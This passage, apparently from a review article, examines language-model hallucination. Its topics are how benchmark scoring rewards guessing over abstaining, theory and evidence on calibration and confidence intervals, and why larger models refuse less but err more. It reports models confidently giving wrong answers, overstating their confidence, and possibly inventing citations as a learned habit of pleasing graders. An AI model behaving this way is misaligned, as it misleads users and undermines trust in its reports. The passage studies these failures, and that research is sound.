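|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | **0.20** |
| Year | 60% | **0.36** | −0.04 | 0 |
| Decade | 90% | 0.27 | **0.17** | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model knows the same things under all three rules, but its best answer is the year under the first, the decade under the second and the day under the third. With graded credit, the year is best for any penalty below 0.3, the decade for penalties between 0.3 and 2.7, and "I don't know" for larger ones. The best answer also depends on the exact credits. On Ellinger and Groh's scale, where a year is worth 0.54 and a decade 0.36, the two would tie if errors carried no penalty.

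Adding a penalty for errors to exact-match grading would stop the model from guessing the day, but it would not make the model say the decade. With a penalty of 1, naming the day loses 0.60 points on average and coarser answers can't earn anything, so the best reply is "I don't know". The user then never learns the decade, even though the model is 90% sure of it. The grading also has to give coarse answers some credit. Kalai and colleagues contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", but they score responses only as right, wrong or abstaining, which they acknowledge is too simple.

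### Why text prediction produces errors

Kalai and colleagues start their argument with pre-training, before any benchmark is involved. They show why a model that learned only from true statements will still make some false ones, by comparing writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if the probability it gives that statement is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of items it misjudges, then the share of errors in the text it writes satisfies

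$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements really occur.

For example, if a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A sensible model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero, and by the formula at least 99.7% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong. The model makes these errors because it has to write a date, even though its probabilities are reasonable.

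Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small. If scaling the probabilities of the model's accepted statements up or down would improve its text predictions, further training would scale them. A well-trained base model is therefore roughly calibrated in this sense, and it makes errors on facts it could not have learned.

The paper also estimates how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen exactly once. The 20% figure holds only for very large datasets. The theorem's correction terms lower the guaranteed error rate to about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because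 capitals appear many times in the training data.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot, as OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also points out. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Calibration in the theorem's sense measures how closely a model's output matches the frequencies of its training text. The program would be badly calibrated in that sense because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the text does, but it could still state accurate confidence in every answer it gave.

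### What the benchmarks reward

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise make something up. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination.

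Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked them for their prominence. That seems the right choice for an argument about the scores developers compete on, but we can infer little from them about less famous tests, some of which accept "I don't know". A few newer measures also penalize errors, including the AA-Omniscience benchmark and the "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

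The 2026 version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers first asked the questions unchanged, then asked them again with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt: right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Usual prompt: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Usual prompt: no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
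| Told to guess: right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Told to guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Told to guess: no answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Under the usual prompt, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from its readiness to answer and not from knowing more. GPT-5-mini also lost little by abstaining, since having to guess added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions.

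### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in each question. A question might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams already announce their penalties. If a benchmark keeps its penalty secret, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no imperfect model can be best under every penalty. A model told the penalty could guess when there is no penalty for mistakes and hold back when the penalty is high.

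The researchers call this *behavioral calibration*, which means giving the most useful answer that meets the stated confidence target. In the bridge example, the best answer is the year at a target of 50%, the decade at 75% and "I don't know" at 95%. The accident witness followed the same rule, except that here the examiner chooses the threshold.

For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties would make developers more willing to adopt a simple safeguard. Four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard looked harmful, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, its score rose from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models improved too. Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard also helped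 when the question stated that errors were free, but in that condition they changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The result shows that a developer can tailor a safeguard to a stated rule, but it doesn't show that one safeguard works best under every rule.

The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all of them would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

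*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker response. The researchers told models about penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points, but the models hardly changed how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% but kept answering. When the researchers counted its answers below the threshold as abstentions, its penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Gemini 3 Flash improved from −0.52 to −0.17, and its remaining loss came from overconfidence, because it stated confidence above the threshold for too many wrong answers.

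A model can abstain more without following the scoring rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than 1 point, when abstention should have risen. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right and asked whether to give it, they barely took the threshold into account, so their failure didn't come only from misjudging what they knew.

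Wording matters in larger models too. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt they used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o abstained too often. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. These were four-option questions, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so it should have answered all of them.

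Stated penalties are therefore a good test of whether a model can adjust its threshold, but current evidence gives little reason to expect that stating them alone will change its behavior. Ordinary users rarely state a penalty anyway, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Calibration and willingness to answer

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still answer questions it should decline. Suppose two models have the same knowledge. Each is 90% sure on 50 questions and 30% sure on another 50, and these confidence levels are accurate. The first model answers everything, stating its confidence each time, and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The second abstains whenever it is less than half sure, and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. Both have an expected calibration error of zero. Accuracy grading favors the first model by 60 points to 45, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer favors the second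 by 40 to 20.

Suppose a third model gives the same 100 answers as the first but without hedging. It gets the same accuracy score, because a grader that only compares answers with a key ignores phrases like "I'm 30% sure". Its calibration is undefined until someone decides what confidence an unhedged answer expresses. A user who takes every unhedged answer as nearly certain will believe 40 wrong ones.

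Accuracy grading rewards a model for answering more questions, and exact-match grading rewards it for giving more specific answers, but neither rewards it for saying "90%" when it is right 60% of the time. A developer who trained only for accuracy could end up with a model that guesses constantly but states its confidence accurately. The scoring theory therefore doesn't explain inflated stated confidence, which needs some further cause, such as raters who prefer confident answers or a model that misjudges its own knowledge.

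Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong. If they are all right, it has the largest possible error, even though it never hallucinates.

Some evidence suggests that models don't fully use the information they have when deciding whether to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining just before its first word. This leaning separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. That is only partly convincing,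 because a signal with an AUROC of 0.81 still misjudges many questions, and a stricter cut-off would also block good answers. Their better evidence is that a small add-on program, trained on the models' internal activity, made the decision to answer or abstain correctly 12 percentage points more often.

### From incentive to cause

Proving that guessing raises a score doesn't show that the score taught models to guess. Vempala, a coauthor of the 2025 paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The link from benchmarks to behavior rests on the claim that developers choose data, training methods and finished models by their scores. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong version of the claim, since OpenAI released it while accuracy-based leaderboards were still the norm, even though it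 left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered.

The most direct reply to the theory comes from Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), who blame the design of the models. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they argue that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only continue patterns in text and have no internal means of telling when they lack grounds for an answer. In their view, better incentives can change how often a model hallucinates but can't remove the cause. They support this with a system that checks each claim against an outside source and blocks the ones that fail, which eliminated false answers in their tests. But a reliable outside check would remove false answers whatever their cause, so its success doesn't favor their explanation. Their stronger claim, that a model has no internal basis for abstaining, fits poorly with the signals that Nguyen and colleagues measured. Their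 doubt that incentives alone could make those signals reliable is more plausible.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models for citations to test whether they invent them out of ignorance or because training rewards it. Some questions had a real but obscure source that a model was unlikely to remember, and others had no correct source. If models invent citations only because they can't recall real ones, they should do it about equally often in both cases. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the incentive to invent was greatest, but the data did not show that pattern. Models with post-training invented far more citations when the prompt asked for sources, which is consistent with either a learned habit of pleasing graders or plain obedience to the request. Naboulsi says that settling the matter would require changing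 the reward during training.

Comparing released models can't replace that experiment, because developers usually change the data, the rewards and the training method together. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on the related question of whether training models to reason better makes them less factual. None isolated a single change that improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions.

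To test the scoring theory properly, researchers would train several copies of one base model, changing only the penalty for wrong answers. They would then make every copy answer every question, to check that the copies could still get the same questions right, and compare how often each abstained when it had the choice. Mohamadi and colleagues did part of this in a 2025 study cited by Moon, training a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models did better than a confidence cut-off applied from outside the model. Rewards can evidently teach a model when to abstain. Whether accuracy scores taught today's chatbots to guess depends on how their developers trained and selected them, and outsiders can't rerun that process with a different penalty.

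## Confidence intervals given by language models

Researchers can ask a language model, as psychologists ask students, for a range that is 95% likely to contain the answer. Most benchmarks reward lucky guesses, but a model that can choose any range can give a wider one instead of guessing. If its ranges contain the answer far less than 95% of the time, they are too narrow for the information it has.

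### The interval score

Coverage alone would be a poor way to rank models, because a model could reach any target with absurdly wide ranges. The *interval score*, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, charges for width as well as for misses. If the range runs from $l$ to $u$ and the requested confidence is $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

Here $d$ is how far the true value lies outside the range, or zero if the range contains it. Lower scores are better. The penalty for a miss rises with the confidence requested. Each unit of distance adds 20 points to the score for a 90% range, 40 for a 95% range and 200 for a 99% range.

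The table scores three estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, when the true number was 159.

| Estimate | Width | Distance from the truth | Score as a 90% range | Score as a 95% range | Score as a 99% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 to 150 | 10 | 9 | 190 | 370 | 1,810 |
| 130 to 170 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 to 300 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Most people in Yaniv and Foster's experiment preferred the interval "140 to 150" over "50 to 300". "140 to 150" also has the better interval score if both are given as 90% confidence intervals, but "50 to 300" scores better if they are given as 95% intervals.

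The best strategy under the interval score is to be honest. Raising the lower end of a 90% range by one unit removes 1 point of penalty for width, but adds 20 points whenever the truth lies below the range. The change improves the expected score only if the chance of that is under 5%, so the best range leaves a 5% chance that the truth lies beyond each end. In ordinary conversation, people decide how much accuracy to give up for a narrower range, but under the interval score the requested confidence determines this tradeoff by setting the penalty for a miss.

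### Coverage that barely rises

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used the interval score in FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimates. Its 500 test questions come from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and ask for orders of magnitude, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models had to give both ends of each interval as whole powers of ten.

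Ranges that language models gave with 99% confidence contained the truth only about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence hardly raised this share. Ranges from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, contained the truth 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

To explain this, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model's answers leave out the tails of its own distribution. In their account, what a model has learned about a quantity implies a spread of possible values, but each answer uses only a random slice of that spread as if it were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a perfect 99% range for the slice contains only about 64% of the total probability.

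This hypothesis makes a different prediction from the idea that speakers simply want to be informative. A speaker who shrinks every range by the same proportion should still gain a lot of coverage when the requested confidence rises. The table compares the two accounts, each set to match GPT-4o-mini's result at 99%. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Confidence requested | GPT-4o-mini's coverage | If it works from a slice | If it shrinks every range equally |
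|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 58% | 44% |
| 95% | 59% | 61% | 51% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The slice fits better, but so would a model that ignored the requested confidence level. Dorst and Mandelkern explain the same pattern in people this way. The answer format may also contribute, since a model that can only answer in whole powers of ten can't widen a range slightly.

One result suggests that GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contain information about the tails that is missing from its stated ranges. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the token probabilities it gave to each power of ten. These ranges contained the truth 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level. At the 90% level they had a worse interval score than the stated ranges (33.3 against 27.9), so part of the gain in coverage came from excessive width. At the 99% level they scored better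 than the stated ranges.

The hypothesis also implies a remedy. If every answer comes from a random slice, the ends of the range should vary when someone repeats the question. Epstein and colleagues prove that the calibrated lower end of a 90% range is then the 5th percentile of all the lower ends the model gives, whatever the size of the slice. The remedy would be worth testing, but the slice is still an assumption, and their main results come from small, inexpensive models that are now several generations old.

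### Larger models and skipped questions

Newer models did worse on a harder set of questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, 100 each from a personality survey, an American health survey, international health records and a jobs website. One question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so a model couldn't simply recall most of them.

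The models' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models had higher coverage than smaller ones from the same company. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%, compared with 14.8% for a smaller model from the same company.

Some of the models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Across these models, more effort made the ranges wider but did not significantly change coverage or accuracy.

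These comparisons are imperfect because the models did not all answer the same questions. Some replies were requests for clarification or refusals to estimate, and others were empty.

| Model | No valid answer, low effort | No valid answer, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 2% | 24% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 25% | 90% | 91% |
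| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 13% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0% | 16% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% | 0% | 6% | 24% |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually used up its reasoning allowance before it could answer. The few questions it did answer were probably easy, which would explain why its measured accuracy was four times as high as at high effort. Skipping hard questions can inflate coverage in the same way. Suppose a model's ranges contain the truth on half of 80 easy questions and on a tenth of 20 hard ones. Its coverage is 42% if it answers everything and 50% if it skips the hard questions, although its ranges are no better.

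Skipping could therefore hide a benefit of reasoning effort. Several models answered more questions at higher effort, and if the extra questions were hard, they would have lowered coverage. Haiku's low coverage is harder to explain by skipping. Haiku skipped a quarter of the questions and Opus skipped hardly any, so if Haiku skipped the hard ones, the true gap in coverage between the two models is even larger.

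The models' ranges were too narrow, and their estimates of percentages on the American health survey also tended to be too low. Their median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. A range centered on 18% has to be very wide to include 40%. Haiku's median error of 90% is so large that it may also reflect confusion about units, such as writing 0.3 for 30%.

### What it takes to correct the ranges

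If a model's past ranges were too narrow, a user can widen its future ones by the right amount. *Conformal prediction* is a method for calculating that amount from questions with known answers.

Hobor and colleagues start with the error-to-precision ratio of each past answer, which is its error divided by the width of its range. Suppose nine past questions give these ratios, from smallest to largest:

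0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 4.0

If each estimate is in the middle of its range, the ranges with ratios of 0.5 or less contained the truth. That is four of the nine, or 44%. Suppose the user wants 80% coverage. When the ratio for a new question is ranked with the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so there is an 80% chance that it is no larger than the eighth-smallest of the nine, 1.5. The user can therefore get 80% coverage by extending each new range to 1.5 times its original width on either side of the estimate.

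If the model gives an estimate of 50% with a range of 40% to 60%, the corrected range is 20% to 80%, which is three times as wide. For 90% coverage, the user must take the ninth ratio, 4.0. The corrected range is then −30% to 130%, which is uninformative because it includes every possible percentage. A 95% range requires at least 19 past questions, because with fewer the calculation calls for a ratio larger than any in the sample.

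In the population study, this correction brought coverage close to 95% for most models and subjects. The ratios it used were typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as making the ranges two to five times as wide, but their formula extends each range by that many widths in both directions from its midpoint, so the corrected ranges are four to ten times as wide. A range of 20% to 30% would become 5% to 45% with a ratio of 2, and 0% to 75% with a ratio of 5, after being cut off at 0%.

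The correction can be worthwhile even though it widens the ranges. FermiEval used a version that extends both ends of every range by the same amount. At the 99% level, it improved GPT-4o-mini's interval score from 238 to 109, because the reduced penalty for misses outweighed the added width.

The method guarantees coverage only on average, and only if the new questions resemble the old ones. A correction learned from questions about salaries may fail on questions about diseases. The correction also gives the model no new knowledge. If the width of a model's intervals is only weakly related to its likely error, the correction will make good estimates look as doubtful as bad ones.

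### Why weaker models miss more often

In the simple trade-off model of how people choose a range, people who know less give wider ranges, and their coverage doesn't fall. Opus and Haiku don't follow that pattern. Haiku's typical error was about four times as large as Opus's. If Haiku's ranges had been as wide as Opus's, and errors were normally distributed, its coverage would have been about 11%, compared with 42.6% for Opus. Its actual coverage was 9.5%. This rough calculation suggests that Haiku hardly widened its ranges to allow for knowing less.

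The trade-off model can reproduce these figures, but only if the weight on being informative is about 0.7 for Opus and 3.3 for Haiku. Both models received the same request for a 95% range, which gave Haiku no more reason than Opus to be precise. It seems more likely that Haiku underestimated its errors.

Another possibility is that models, like Ackerman and Goldsmith's students, avoid giving absurdly wide ranges. If they learned this habit from human text, their ranges would stop widening at some point, and the models with the least accurate estimates would miss most often. Coverage can't distinguish this habit from a failure to gauge how inaccurate the estimates are. Researchers could separate the two by fixing the width of the range and asking only for the confidence.

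### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues tested language models on six question sets in a preregistered study, meaning that they published their planned analysis before running it. The models showed the hard-easy effect across the six sets, but those sets differ in many ways besides difficulty. One of them, LifeEval, varies the difficulty of a single kind of question.

LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. LifeEval calculates the actual probability from US government life tables. For example, a guess about an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years, while a guess about a newborn is very unlikely to be within one.

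The models gave higher confidence when the guess was allowed a wider margin of error, but their confidence rose less than the true probability did. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

The question includes the permitted error, so a model has the information it needs to recognize that a one-year target is hard. This rules out one explanation for the result, that the hard-easy effect can arise without any mistake when respondents can't tell how hard a question is. A wish to be informative can't explain the result either, because the researchers chose the interval width.

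The effect was much weaker in *reasoning models*, which have extra training in working through problems step by step.

| | Actual chance of being right | Stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
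| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope measures how much overconfidence rises as the questions get harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence adjusts to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it hardly changes. Haiku 3 stated about the same confidence whether its guess had to be within one year or within 20 years.

The reasoning models and the other models guessed almost equally well, and both came close to the 56.8% accuracy of the best possible guesses. Knowledge of life expectancy therefore explains little of the difference in calibration. The reasoning models were better at judging how likely their guesses were to be right. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

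This makes it more plausible that weaker models give narrow ranges because they misjudge their errors. But the reasoning models were also generally newer, and in LifeEval a model can work out the right confidence through careful arithmetic. It is harder to calculate how reliable a half-remembered statistic is. In the one pair of models that differed mainly in size, the larger had the higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.185 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters against 0.142 with 8 billion.

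### When width does and doesn't follow error

People's ranges are too narrow, but they get wider when people know less. The evidence for models is more mixed. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a full probability distribution instead of a range. The 178 questions were about salaries, company finance and health. Most combined several conditions, as in a question about the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

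The baseline for accuracy was an estimate from five randomly chosen people, companies or job postings. Most models were no more accurate on average than this baseline. The models' stated uncertainty was a useful guide to their error on health questions, but much less useful on salary and finance questions.

The models were overconfident about finance and health but underconfident about salaries. People, by contrast, almost never give ranges that are too wide. The salary result also counts against the models having a general tendency to sacrifice accuracy for precision, which should have made them overconfident about all three subjects.

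Asking people for probabilities across all possible answers reduces their overprecision. Renda and colleagues tried something similar by having models estimate five percentiles before settling on a distribution. Neither this, a new system prompt, nor more reasoning effort made much difference.

Wide ranges can also miss the true value because they are in the wrong place. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict how well four programs would infer causes and effects from data, then ran each program 100 times on each of 13 datasets to find its average performance. The models' ranges contained that average only 15.9% of the time, even though they were 8 to 27 times as wide as the 95% confidence interval the researchers calculated from the runs.

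The comparison makes those widths look more excessive than they are. A confidence interval for an average shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 100 runs, it is about a tenth as wide as a range that covers 95% of individual runs. One of the three prompts asked for that kind of range, so a perfect answer to it would have been about ten times as wide as the confidence interval. The other two prompts did not mention 95%, and the researchers averaged the answers to all three. The 15.9% therefore doesn't measure how well the models give 95% ranges, though it does show that they expected the wrong results.

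Venkatesh and colleagues also report that seven of the eight models gave ranges that contained the average less often than random ranges did (36.5% of the time). The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.4%. But for a score between 0 and 1, a range with two random ends spans a third of the scale on average. A model's ranges could contain the average less often and still be more useful if they were much narrower. An interval score would have shown whether they were.

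### Newer models

The shortfall is smaller when newer models make forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the shortage of silver in 2025. The models could search a collection of older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%. Grok 4 came second with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 third with 75.3%, while the lowest coverage was 61.5%.

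Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had higher coverage than their predecessors. One would expect the opposite if greater capability led models to give overly narrow intervals. But coverage can rise without better forecasts. GPT-5.4 had slightly higher coverage than the older GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%) but a clearly worse interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko calculate that score from logarithms, so a range of 100 to 200 gets the same penalty for width as one of 1 million to 2 million, and large quantities don't dominate the result.

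These models also adjusted their ranges to the requested confidence level, but too little. When no level was requested, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. Asking for 90% confidence raised that to 75%, about a third of the way to 90%. In a further test, models widened their ranges as the target rose from 80% to 95%, but the share containing the truth fell further below the target. These results differ from those of the people who ignored the requested level, and from FermiEval, where results stayed flat as the level changed.

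In this part of the forecasting study, where the models had background information to reason about, more reasoning effort helped some of them. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, and its interval score also improved. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. In the population study, extra effort did not make Opus more accurate, perhaps because those questions mostly tested what it remembered.

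A model's coverage can also vary between studies and with the size of the answer. Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 43% of the time when Hobor and colleagues asked for 95% ranges, and up to 73% of the time when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 90% ranges. Within the forecasting study, most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000.

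The most recent models still give ranges that are too narrow when they analyze data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each task came with a short story and usually a dataset, and the model could write and run programs to find the answer. One story described farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigation, and a task based on it could ask how to estimate the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. In the harder tasks, noisy measurements replaced some of the important variables.

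The models' 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect too rarely in both versions of the test. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centered close to the truth but was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra was the best model at judging which questions the data could answer, and it got 90% of the yes-or-no and similar tasks right in the harder version. It still finished fourth overall because its intervals were worse than its estimates. Only some of the numerical tasks asked for intervals, so small differences between models mean little.

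A model whose range is too narrow but centered on the truth has underestimated only how far off its answer might be. One possible cause is that standard statistical formulas allow for chance variation in a sample but not for mistakes in the analysis. If a model treats a noisy measurement as exact, the formula will give too narrow a range even if the arithmetic is correct. Soll and colleagues found a similar mistake in people's estimates of commute times.

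## Small and large models compared

In the population study by Hobor and colleagues, larger models' ranges contained the truth more often than those of smaller models from the same company. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in the best-known paper on size, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024).

A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often release a *family* of models that share a design but differ in size. Qwen2.5, for example, runs from 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) to 72B. Comparing models within a family comes closest to testing the effect of size alone, although developers may also change the data or the tuning from one size to the next.

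### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and BLOOM, an open family from a group of scientists. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, by coauthor Moros-Daval (2025), summarizes the design. Some models were "scaled up", meaning they were bigger or had trained for longer on more text. Others were "shaped up" with instruction tuning or learning from human feedback. All of them answered questions from five benchmarks, including addition and geography, that ranged from easy to hard by human standards. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusing or hedging).

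The larger and more heavily tuned models got more answers right but avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never refused to answer and gave plausible wrong answers instead. José Hernández-Orallo, a coauthor, told *Nature* that the models "are answering almost everything these days."

This can happen even if the answering threshold stays the same, although it looks like the threshold has fallen. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated and answer only when their confidence is above 60%. On 100 questions, the smaller model has 90% confidence in 20 answers and 30% in the other 80. The larger model has 90% confidence in 20 answers, 70% in 60 and 30% in the remaining 20.

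| | Right | Wrong | Avoided | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 60% threshold | 18 | 2 | 80 | 2% |
| Larger model, 60% threshold | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Smaller model, no threshold | 42 | 58 | 0 | 100% |

The larger model makes ten times as many errors because many more of its answers clear the threshold. Only the model in the last row has become more willing to assert an answer. We can't distinguish these two changes by counting correct, incorrect and avoidant answers unless we also know how likely the model was to be right on the questions it stopped avoiding.

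A model with a fixed confidence threshold for answering should avoid more questions as they get harder, but Zhou and colleagues found that avoidance did not rise with difficulty. Moros-Daval gives the example of a model that confidently gives a wrong sum for two 100-digit numbers. Its chance of being right is close to zero, so either it had practically no threshold or it greatly overestimated its accuracy on long additions.

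The errors also turned up where users would not look for them. Newer models seemed able to add 50-digit numbers but could get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. People would trust a human who can do the harder sum to do the easier one.

To find out whether users catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues had people check the models' answers. The checkers misjudged them 10% to 40% of the time, according to Futurism. AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, adds that people could recognize a hard task but still often accepted a wrong answer, even though they could reply "I'm not sure". A refusal can't mislead anyone this way, so turning refusals into errors does some harm even if the model also gets more answers right.

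Several outside experts commented on the paper in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). One noted that the checkers were not experts, and another doubted that many people use chatbots for anagrams and long additions. A third, Pablo Haya, pointed out that the models dated from 2023. Haya tried some of the paper's questions on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. According to the press release, the researchers still found a lack of proper abstention in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These findings are compatible, because a model can make fewer mistakes and still not decline questions it can't answer. All of these models are now old, and the study is most useful as a record of the changes from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

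### Repetition gives way to invention

Small base models often fail to answer because they get stuck repeating themselves, not because they are cautious. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of facts. Their cleanest comparison used Pythia, a family of base models in eight sizes, all trained on the same data.

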